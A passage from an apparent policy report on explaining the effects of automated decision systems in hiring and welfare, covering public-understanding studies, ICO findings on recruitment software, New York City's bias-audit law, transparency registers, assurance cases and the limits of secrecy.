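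Only nine of these 388 questions, about 2%, were directly about the consequences of using the system. Another 14 were about relations between people, such as whether counsellors and job seekers could still have a proper conversation, and nine were about whether using the system was right. Even with these included, only about 8% of the questions concerned effects. The totals are approximate because the counts given for the topics within "context" add up to 78.

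This probably understates people's interest. Halfway through, the researchers handed out a list of questions that came from AI practitioners, and many of the technical questions came up only after that. Seeing "What kind of algorithm was used?" on the list may well have prompted people to ask it. The participants were also voting on a system as citizens rather than being assessed by it. A job seeker who had just received a low score would presumably ask how it affected her chances of getting a training place.

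Participants asked twice as often (18 times) why the organisation wanted the system, mostly about the employment algorithm. The ICO's five items for an impact explanation do not include the organisation's reason, but people can hardly judge the benefits a deployer claims without knowing it. If a benefits agency wants software mainly to save money, it should say so in the explanation.

Effects look much more important when researchers ask whether an AI system should be built. In *Diverse Perspectives on AI*, Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025) asked 197 people this about various systems, and what would change their minds. About 53% of the answers mentioned how well the system works, 42% its impact on society and 32% how people would use it, with some answers mentioning more than one. For AI that would do the job of a professional, such as a lawyer or an official who decides who is eligible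 for government support, impact on society came up most often (50.6%), ahead of how well the system works (46.4%).

That four-point lead is uncertain because a language model sorted the answers, and it agreed only moderately with human coders on these two categories. Many of the concerns about society were about AI taking people's jobs, which matters to a lawyer but is not what a client most needs to know. Still, effects clearly matter to people when they judge whether a use of AI is acceptable, even if few would think to ask a researcher about "consequences".

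### What job seekers say they want

The best UK evidence on hiring comes from Revealing Reality's *Understanding public perceptions towards automated decision-making in recruitment* (2025), which the ICO commissioned and drew on in its March 2026 report on recruitment. The agency held online focus groups with 33 people who had recently applied for jobs. Almost all of them wanted employers to be open about when they use automated decisions, how the automation works, what data it uses and how much a human oversees it. Several wanted to know before they applied, and one said this would let people decide whether to continue, which is much the same reason the ICO gives.

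The headline of Moss (2025), *Job seekers crave transparency for ADM in recruitment*, overstates the research it reports. Many participants admitted that they probably would not look for the information and do not look at employers' privacy policies now. A minority did not want full openness because they feared it would help applicants who are good at gaming the system. Some applicants for entry-level jobs wanted openness for that reason.

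The ICO also makes the participants sound keener on automation than they were. It reports that people accepted that automated decisions can be fairer and more consistent, but Revealing Reality attributes this view to only some of them. Most participants assumed humans make better decisions, and all disliked the idea of fully automated hiring. The study had 33 participants, and the researchers recruited one group of them for their negative attitudes, so it can show the range of opinions but not how common each one is.

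Participants worried a good deal about bias, but they mostly asked for information about the process. For example, they did not ask how an employer would monitor the software's effects. This may be because they knew so little about the software. None could remember an employer telling them about automated decisions during an application, and the ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) confirms that job seekers do not always know how employers use AI. People cannot ask about the effects of a system they have never heard of, so a deployer should not assume that people who ask no questions are uninterested.

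### Do people understand the answers?

Schmude and colleagues asked participants to rate their own understanding before and after half an hour of questions and answers. Four ratings rose and six fell. A job seeker whose rating fell had probably learned something, saying, "Because we talked, I realized that I don't understand it." By contrast, a retired participant who claimed to understand the wristband well referred to television programmes about AI. Self-ratings are therefore a poor guide to whether an explanation has worked. A deployer should ask factual questions instead, as the Behavioural Insights Team did in its experiments on privacy notices.

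Nine participants became more confident about their vote, and the increase did not depend on whether they thought they understood the system better. An explanation can apparently make people more confident about a decision without making them feel better informed.

Some participants preferred to rely on someone else's judgement and asked the researcher how he would vote. This is reasonable with a complicated subject if the other person is independent and knows it well. A benefits agency could make such help easier to find by briefing advice charities on its software's effects, as well as writing to claimants. Schmude and colleagues similarly recommend that researchers work with organisations that already help people with money, education and legal problems.

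Wording also affects how well people understand a risk. Bogucka and colleagues cite research in which people who are less comfortable with numbers understood "3 out of 10" better than "30%".

### Do people act on them?

A test of a one-page impact card by Bogucka and colleagues gives some evidence on whether this information helps people. Members of the public were given either the card or a full report and asked to email the organisation behind an AI system, thanking it or asking it to remove the system, and to give reasons. Two of the researchers then scored the emails out of five without knowing which document each writer had read. The average was 2.92 with the card and 1.91 with the report, a large difference of about 0.9 standard deviations. Emails written with the card also contained more arguments, 2.3 on average compared with 1.6.

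This is encouraging, because an email asking an organisation to remove a system is somewhat like a complaint about a decision. But even with the card, the average email was only middling. The participants were also paid to read the card and write the email, whereas a rejected applicant has to find the time and energy for both.

Other experiments suggest that information changes choices less than one might hope. In the study by Ma, Rajtmajer and colleagues of parents and a children's learning website, nearly everyone agreed to the privacy policy whether or not they had understood it. Job seekers in the survey by Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt favoured hiring systems that offered a human evaluation, but the employers were imaginary, and nobody in either study stood to lose a job or a benefit.

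Information can also change people's minds in opposite directions. In the interviews by Schmude and colleagues, views of the employment algorithm's risks and benefits shifted a great deal after the questions, with some people coming to see it as more useful and others as more dangerous. Five of the 12 participants voted for it, six voted against it and one did not vote. A deployer that gives an honest impact explanation should expect some people to like its system less.

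### Does the process seem fairer?

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a 2018 US experiment in which people saw algorithmic decisions as less fair when the task seemed to need human judgement, such as hiring or evaluating someone's work. They thought the algorithm lacked intuition and found it dehumanising for a machine to evaluate people. An employer that wants its hiring software to seem fair therefore starts at a disadvantage.

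Information about how people can challenge a decision seems to help. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) reports research in which the chance to contest a decision made the procedure seem fairer, but which found no evidence that human oversight did. The oversight result seems to conflict with the job seekers' preference for human evaluation. One possible reason is that a recruiter who evaluates an applicant reads her CV, whereas a manager who oversees the software may never see it. Applicants may reasonably care more about evaluation than oversight. If so, an explanation that says "you can ask a recruiter to read your application" is much better than one that says "our staff oversee the system".

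The result of a decision may affect how fair people think a system is more than information about the system does. In *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020), participants were randomly told that an algorithm had passed or failed them. They also read how its developers had built it, whether a human took part in the decision, and whether its error rates were similar for different groups. Participants rated the algorithm as fairer when it had passed them, and this effect was stronger than that of learning that the algorithm was very biased against some groups.

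A deployer that surveys people about fairness should therefore report the answers of people who got a favorable decision separately from the answers of those who didn't. An employer that asks only its new recruits whether the hiring software treated them fairly will probably get a good score, however the software treats everyone else.

Results are hard to compare across studies because researchers do not measure the same thing. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* cites a 2021 review of 83 papers on trust in AI-assisted decisions, which found that many definitions of trust were incomplete or missing. A person who "trusts" a lender's software may expect it to be accurate, or may be willing to let it decide about her loan, and an explanation could affect one without the other.

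### Trust in safeguards that do not work

If a description of a safeguard makes a process seem fairer, it may do so even when the safeguard is useless. A benefits agency can truthfully write "You can ask an official to review your case" whether its officials overturn a third of suspensions or none. A claimant cannot tell from this sentence which is true, so there is no reason to expect her trust to depend on how often reviews succeed. If they never do, reading the sentence might leave her worse off, because she might rely on the review and not warn her landlord that the rent may be late.

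Bogucka and colleagues describe a test in which Bracamonte and co-authors showed non-experts shorter and longer cards about an AI model. People found the longer cards harder to understand, but the short card made them trust the AI slightly less. This suggests that a deployer could gain a little trust by adding text that makes its explanation harder to understand. The 2020 experiment on passing and failing also gives reason for caution, since people's own results affected their judgement more than evidence of bias did.

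People can find faults in a system when an explanation gives them something specific to judge. One job counsellor interviewed by Schmude and colleagues asked what "regional labor market" meant in the algorithm. It was partly a stand-in for where a person lives, which the counsellor called "quite discriminatory". Another counsellor was convinced by the algorithm at first, but after asking about it decided it was not ready and voted against it. Neither would have had much to object to if they had only been told that experts had checked the system for fairness.

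It would therefore be sensible for the agency to publish a safeguard's results when it tells people the safeguard exists. It could write, "Last year 1,000 people asked for a review. We restarted payments for 310 of them, after four days on average." If it had restarted payments for only 12 people, after 19 days on average, a claimant would know not to count on a review. This depends on the figures being true, which she cannot check herself.

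### How to test an impact explanation

Bogucka and colleagues came close to a direct test with the impact card, which lists a system's benefits, its risks, the steps taken against each risk and ways to report a problem. But they compared the card with a longer report that had much the same content, so they tested the form of the information and not whether having it helps. They also used two imaginary supermarket systems, one that recognised customers' faces at the checkout and one that read number plates in the car park, and did not measure trust or perceived fairness. They later designed a card for a system that helps allocate housing benefit, but only as an example.

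A fuller trial could use the benefits agency from the housing support example. The agency would assign new applicants at random to one of three notices:

- the ordinary notice, which states that software helps choose which claims to check
- the ordinary notice with an impact explanation
- the ordinary notice with general reassurance of the same length

The reassurance serves as a comparison, because any extra text might make the agency seem more considerate. If it works as well as the impact explanation, the explanation's effect does not come from its content. All applicants would have the same right to a review and the same access to officials.

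| What the trial would find out | What the agency would measure |
|---|---|
| Whether people look for more | How many open the full assessment, or phone to ask about effects |
| Whether they understand | Answers a week later to three factual questions, such as how long a suspension lasts |
| Whether they act | How many send payslips, ask for a review or warn their landlord, and how many miss a rent payment |
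| Whether they think the process fair | The same short survey before and after the result, with separate figures for people whose payments stopped |
| Whether the notice does harm | How many people who are entitled to support give up their application |

Suppose 10% of applicants with irregular earnings would send payslips after the ordinary notice, and the agency hopes the impact explanation will raise this to 15%. It would need about 680 such applicants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Rarer outcomes are harder to study. The agency forecast that 58 of the 8,000 households it needlessly suspends each year would lose their homes. To detect even a halving of that rate, it would need about 6,450 needlessly suspended households in each group, and enrolling them would take more than a year and a half even with only two groups. Missed rent payments are more common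 and happen sooner, so they are a better measure for a trial.

The agency could not test on real claimants whether people trust safeguards that do not work, because it would have to give some of them a useless review. Researchers could test this in an online experiment with two fictional agencies, one where half of all reviews succeed and one where only one in 20 do. Some participants would learn only that they can ask for a review, and others would also see the success rate. The table gives invented results, as average trust out of 100.

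| What participants read | Half of reviews succeed | One in 20 succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| "You can ask for a review" | 65 | 65 |
| The same, with the success rate | 70 | 40 |

With results like these, people who saw only the bare statement would trust a bad agency as much as a good one, but showing them the success rate would correct this. If the bottom row also showed no difference, publishing the figures would not be enough, and the agency would need another way to make them clear.

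The experiment should include a decision with money at stake, because people may not act on the trust they report. For instance, participants could pay 20p for a review that earns them £1 if it succeeds. A review is worth 50p on average at the good agency and 5p at the bad one, so paying makes sense only at the good one. A participant who pays at the bad agency has relied on a safeguard that rarely works.

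## How can anyone check that an impact explanation is true?

If a benefits agency tells a claimant that it restarted payments after 310 of 1,000 reviews, she cannot check the figure herself because the agency holds the records. The agency also gains if she believes it.

The guidance from the ICO and the Turing gives her some grounds for suspicion, because it lists reassurance as one purpose of an impact explanation. Its chapter *Benefits and risks* adds that explaining decisions makes good business sense, since it may build trust and give an organisation an edge over its competitors. When the ICO reviewed the guidance after a year, it consulted 56 organisations that use AI to make decisions about their customers. *Reflecting on the first year of the ‘Explaining decisions made with AI’* (Hackston, 2021) describes their positive feedback but mentions none from the customers.

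A critic could object that deployers will write whatever calms people down. Asking for detail may not help, because an invented figure looks just like a real one and is more convincing than a vague promise.

A specific claim, once recorded, can later be held against the organisation that made it, so lying carries a risk that being vague does not. "We monitor our system regularly" is almost impossible to disprove. But if an agency writes "310 out of 1,000 cases" and the true figure is 12, an auditor can count the cases, a court can ask for the records, and an official who knows the truth can tell a journalist.

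This seems right, but it works only if somebody can access the evidence and the deployer cannot stay vague. It also assumes that the deployer has done the work and has something specific to report. Many employers have not done that work for hiring, where the evidence is best.

### What the ICO found among employers

*Recruitment rewired* relies on information that more than 30 employers volunteered to the ICO between March 2025 and January 2026. The ICO did not audit or investigate them. Employers with the most to hide presumably did not volunteer, so practice elsewhere may be worse.

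In *Transparency and safeguards*, a chapter of the report, the ICO writes that it saw no substantial evidence that employers gave candidates meaningful information about the likely consequences for them, and none that they gave information about the tools' accuracy. One employer's privacy policy stated only that screening "may be automated". Others referred candidates to the software supplier's privacy notice, where candidates cannot learn how a particular employer uses a score.

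One employer used a chatbot to interview candidates and software to decide whom to invite to a face-to-face interview. The follow-up emails told candidates they had a right to human intervention, but the employer had no method for handling such requests, so the statement was false in practice. A candidate could have discovered this only by asking for a review and waiting.

The records behind the explanations were often poor too. According to the ICO's *DPIAs*, several employers had neither carried out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) nor realised they needed one. Many of those that had done one left the risk section unfinished or identified no risks, and somebody had usually signed off the document anyway. In one company, a single member of the legal team wrote, reviewed and approved the assessment. The employer with the chatbot identified risks and rated the overall remaining risk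 as "very high", but took no measures to reduce it and did not consult the ICO.

An employer that left its risk section empty cannot truthfully explain how it considered its software's effects. The employer with the chatbot could give a truthful explanation, but it would have to tell the people affected that it concluded the system posed a very high risk to them and went ahead.

The findings on monitoring are more mixed. The ICO's *Fairness, bias and discrimination* says that many employers reported good practice such as trials, bias dashboards and monthly bias reviews. But the ICO's *Key findings* describe the employers that regularly reviewed outcomes for bias as "outliers". Perhaps many employers had a dashboard but only a few studied what happened to candidates. One employer graded candidates green, amber or red, and maintained that red did not necessarily mean rejection. It did not track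 how often human reviewers offered jobs to candidates with red scores, so it could not have known how much a red score mattered.

The ICO sent recommendations and a deadline to the employers that were probably making solely automated decisions. By the time it published the report, 16 had confirmed that they would act, according to the ICO's *Next steps*, but this does not show that they did. The report also does not name employers or tools, or cover actual harm to candidates, so a job seeker cannot use it to check what a particular company told her.

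### New York City's bias audits

New York City tried to make employers publish evidence. Under Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, an employer that uses certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test them for race and sex bias every year. It must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators looked for these documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). The other 373 employers without a published audit may not have broken the law. Some may not have used such a tool, and others may have put the report where the students could not find it. The law also covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers with identical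 software can therefore have different duties, and each judges for itself whether it is covered. The researchers call it "null compliance" when outsiders cannot tell whether a missing document breaks the law.

This weakens what might otherwise be a pressure on employers to publish their results. If applicants could treat missing results as bad news, employers with good results would publish them to avoid suspicion, and only those with the worst results would not. But in New York, there are so many innocent reasons for not publishing that applicants can't assume the results are bad. Employers also have a financial reason not to publish. *Null Compliance* puts the maximum penalty for breaking the law at $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case that relied on a published audit could cost an employer much more.

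The published audits also have serious gaps. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analysed all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024, in 44 reports. The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. US regulators use a ratio below 0.8 as a rough sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. In 53% of the audits, at least one group's ratio was below 0.8.

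Auditors had no race or sex data for some applicants in 83% of the audits, and this can matter a great deal. Suppose a tool selects 100 of 200 men (50%) and 90 of 200 women (45%), so the women's ratio is 0.9. Another 50 applicants did not give their sex. To find the possible range, Gerchick and colleagues assume that all the missing people belong to one group and leave the other group's rate unchanged:

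- If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's rate would be 90 ÷ 250, or 36%, and the ratio 0.72.
- If all 50 were women and the tool selected them all, the rate would be 140 ÷ 250, or 56%, and the ratio 1.12.

With this method, 70% of the ratios they examined could actually be below 0.8. They accept that such an extreme pattern is unlikely. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

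Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law, but that may change. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November client note from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the city's consumer and worker protection department has more staff, a new research division and an interest in algorithmic decision-making. The firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now.

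### Published assessments and registers

A public register gives claims a date and a fixed place, so people can compare them with what happens later. The UK's register of algorithmic tools uses a template called the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS). It had 59 records in May 2025, according to Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus*, a later but undated count, has 136 records from 73 public bodies. The register has grown fast, but nobody can say what share of tools it covers without a count of those in use.

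Public bodies write their own records. Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* reports that in March 2026 the government analysed how well the records increase public understanding and trust. A false record could also be easy to understand and increase trust, so measuring these effects does not establish whether the records are true.

The Dutch register's entry for Smart Check, the welfare model that Amsterdam abandoned after a pilot, fails on two of the five items an impact explanation needs. It still lists benefits that the pilot did not confirm, and it gives no monitoring results. A resident who relied on the entry would conclude that the city had given up a better and fairer system.

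But the entry also supports the reply to the sceptic. The city had recorded what it expected, so readers can compare those expectations with the results that journalists published. The journalists did need the city's cooperation to get those results.

Canada's published assessments give more detail, and a careful reader can sometimes find a weakness from the text alone, such as the federal pay assistant's low rating for effects on employees' finances. But these assessments are mostly forecasts, so they cannot show what happened after launch.

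A legal duty to publish does not guarantee useful records. In Australia, AI transparency statements became mandatory for federal bodies in February 2025. A year later, researchers found that many bodies' statements were hard to find or uninformative (ADM+S, *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds*, 2026). In the US, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argue in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that the Department of Homeland Security has not met even the minimal standards for its public list of AI uses.

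People also can't hold a deployer to a record that has disappeared. New York City has no central collection of audits, and Gerchick and colleagues noticed employers and auditors posting each new audit at the same web address as the last, which erased the old one. They had to drop one report from their study because it disappeared from the web before they had saved it properly. They recommend that employers keep old audits online and send every audit to the enforcement agency, which would publish them in one place. Deployers should do the same with impact explanations, because a company could otherwise remove an inconvenient promise at any time.

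### Independent audits

An auditor with access to a deployer's records can find problems that an outside reader cannot. The ICO (2024) audited consenting suppliers of AI recruitment tools, which accepted all its recommendations at least in part. According to Simmons & Simmons' *AI in recruitment*, the ICO found no standard threshold for accuracy, and one supplier aimed only for "at least better than random". Another may have tested its tool on its training data, so it missed problems with accuracy and bias. An employer relying on either supplier could have told applicants in good faith that its software was "tested for accuracy".

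How much an audit shows depends on what the auditor examines. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that New York's rules do not specify whether an audit should cover only the tool or the whole hiring process. They also leave auditors to decide how to get access, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Some auditors have used this freedom badly, producing audits that show nothing about the tool's effects on anyone. Gerchick and colleagues found that 16% of the reports used test data instead of real applicants' records, and in some cases the auditor had generated applicants' scores at random.

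Even an audit based on real applicants may not cover the employer that publishes it. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, and an employer can rely on an audit that contains none of its own data. Gerchick and colleagues found several employers whose audits had many identical results. But one employer may interview everyone who scores above 50 and another only those above 80, so the same tool could have very different effects on their applicants.

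An auditor's verdict also needs careful reading because the company under audit usually pays for it. One auditing firm in New York declared whether each tool had "passed" its standards, even when it had no race or sex data for most of the applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that firm had failed a tool. Applicants can therefore learn very little from a pass, though the firm wasn't necessarily too lenient, since clients may have kept bad results to themselves.

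The same law allows a broader audit. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) sets out criteria for how the employer governs the tool and assesses its risks, as well as for selection rates. An auditor checking an impact explanation could ask for the evidence behind each statement. To check the benefits agency's claim that payments stop for about three weeks, she could pick 100 suspensions at random from the payment records. If their lengths had a standard deviation of one week, the average would have a margin of error of about 0.2 weeks. She should choose the sample herself, because the agency could otherwise pick the shortest suspensions.

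She would find it much harder to tell whether the agency had left out an important effect. The payment records contain nothing about people who stopped claiming, and she would have to know to look for those people.

### Assurance cases

In an assurance case, an organisation sets out a claim, the argument for it and the evidence that the argument relies on, so that others can challenge each step. Engineers use the method to argue that railways and nuclear plants are safe. The ICO and The Alan Turing Institute include an annexe on it in their guidance.

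Suppose the benefits agency has decided to keep paying people while it checks their claims. Its assurance case for one effect might look like this (the figures are invented).

| Part | What the agency writes |
|---|---|
| Claim | Our checks no longer leave people with correct claims short of rent money. |
| Argument | A check can leave someone short if we stop, delay or reduce a payment. We now pay as normal during checks, so this should not happen. |
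| Evidence | Last year we checked 8,000 households whose claims turned out to be correct. Our records show that we paid 7,960 of them in full and on time. |
| Evidence against | We paid the other 40 late, by nine days on average, because of a computer fault. |

The evidence does not support the claim as written. The agency would have to change it to "199 out of 200 households", and should also tell people what to do if their payment is late. A sceptic could also challenge the argument by pointing out that someone on a zero-hours contract may lose a shift to attend an interview about her claim, and then be short of rent money even though the agency paid her on time. The agency would need to ask people about lost earnings, because its payment records cannot show whether this happened.

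If the agency had published only the claim, a reader could have questioned only the agency's honesty. The full case is too long for most claimants, but the agency could link to it from the short explanation, and an advice charity or auditor could study it.

The agency still chooses which claims to defend. It could build an excellent case about late payments and none about people too frightened to apply. An outside body, or a panel of claimants, should therefore help decide which effects need a case. Someone also has to check the evidence, since a well-constructed argument can rest on a false figure.

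### Complaints and court cases

Recipients can test an explanation by relying on it. If the agency promises a review within four days and a claimant waits 19, she knows the promise was false in her case, but not whether her case was a rare exception. A court can order an organisation to hand over its records, which may reveal a pattern, but few people will sue over a single missed interview or a few weeks' rent.

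When the ICO asked employers, they almost always said that rejected candidates rarely queried or contested a decision. The ICO could not explain why. Candidates may have accepted the decisions, but many did not know that software had made them or how to challenge them. An employer should therefore not present a low number of complaints as evidence that its software works well. If the software wrongly rejected 15 people for every vacancy and one in 100 of them complained, the employer would receive about one complaint for every seven vacancies.

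Enforcement of New York's law depends heavily on complaints. According to *Null Compliance*, the law gives applicants no right to sue and the city no power to look for violations on its own initiative. As of 2024, the researchers knew of no complaints. To complain, an applicant would have had to suspect that an employer used a tool, that the law covered it, and that the employer had published nothing.

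A regulator must also have the capacity to deal with complaints. Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reports that critics accused the ICO of ignoring thousands of complaints, threatened legal action and called its new system for sorting complaints a "digital bin". These are accusations and not findings, but a deployer that directs people to the regulator should not imply that they will get a quick answer.

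### Secrecy and gaming

Deployers often say they withhold information because competitors might copy their software or people might learn how to cheat it. These are better reasons for withholding how a model works than for withholding its effects. A rival lender could learn something useful from the weight a model gives to each part of a credit history, but it could not rebuild the model from knowing that a rejected applicant must wait three months to reapply. Knowing that a benefits check lasts three weeks does not help a dishonest claimant avoid one.

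*Benefits and risks* broadly supports this distinction. The ICO does not expect its types of explanation to reveal source code or trade secrets in normal use, though it gives the importance of each factor in the model as an example of a detail that might need protection. It accepts that organisations may need to say less when they are looking for fraud, "particularly about the rationale explanation". It sees few risks in other settings, and notes that people who know the reasons for decisions can often change their behaviour in legitimate ways. It wants organisations to be open by default, and to justify and document anything they withhold.

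Some information about effects reveals how a model works. Advice on getting a better outcome is the clearest case, because it names the factors that matter. Results for separate groups can also reveal them. If the benefits agency publishes that households with irregular earnings receive 45% of its mistaken flags, a dishonest claimant may report a steady wage. But honest people with irregular earnings need this warning most, so that they can send payslips in advance. The agency could publish it and also randomly check some claims from people with steady earnings, so that nobody could rely on escaping a check.

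Details of what a fraud model fails to detect are more dangerous to publish. "We miss most false claims about childcare costs" would be useful to an auditor, but it would encourage cheating if the agency published it. Small numbers can also identify individuals. If the agency reported that one household in a village had lost its home after a check, the neighbours would know which one.

A company may claim that information is a trade secret when it is merely embarrassing. A supplier might, for example, forbid its customers to publish error rates because the figures would help competitors win business. The deployer should negotiate this restriction before signing the contract, since it cannot give applicants an honest account of mistaken rejections if it has agreed to hide how many there are.

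A deployer with a good reason to withhold information from the public can still show it to an auditor or regulator in confidence, much as EU law already requires in disputes over trade secrets. The deployer could then write in its public explanation, "We have not published which kinds of false claim our software misses, because people could use this to cheat. Our auditor has seen the figures."
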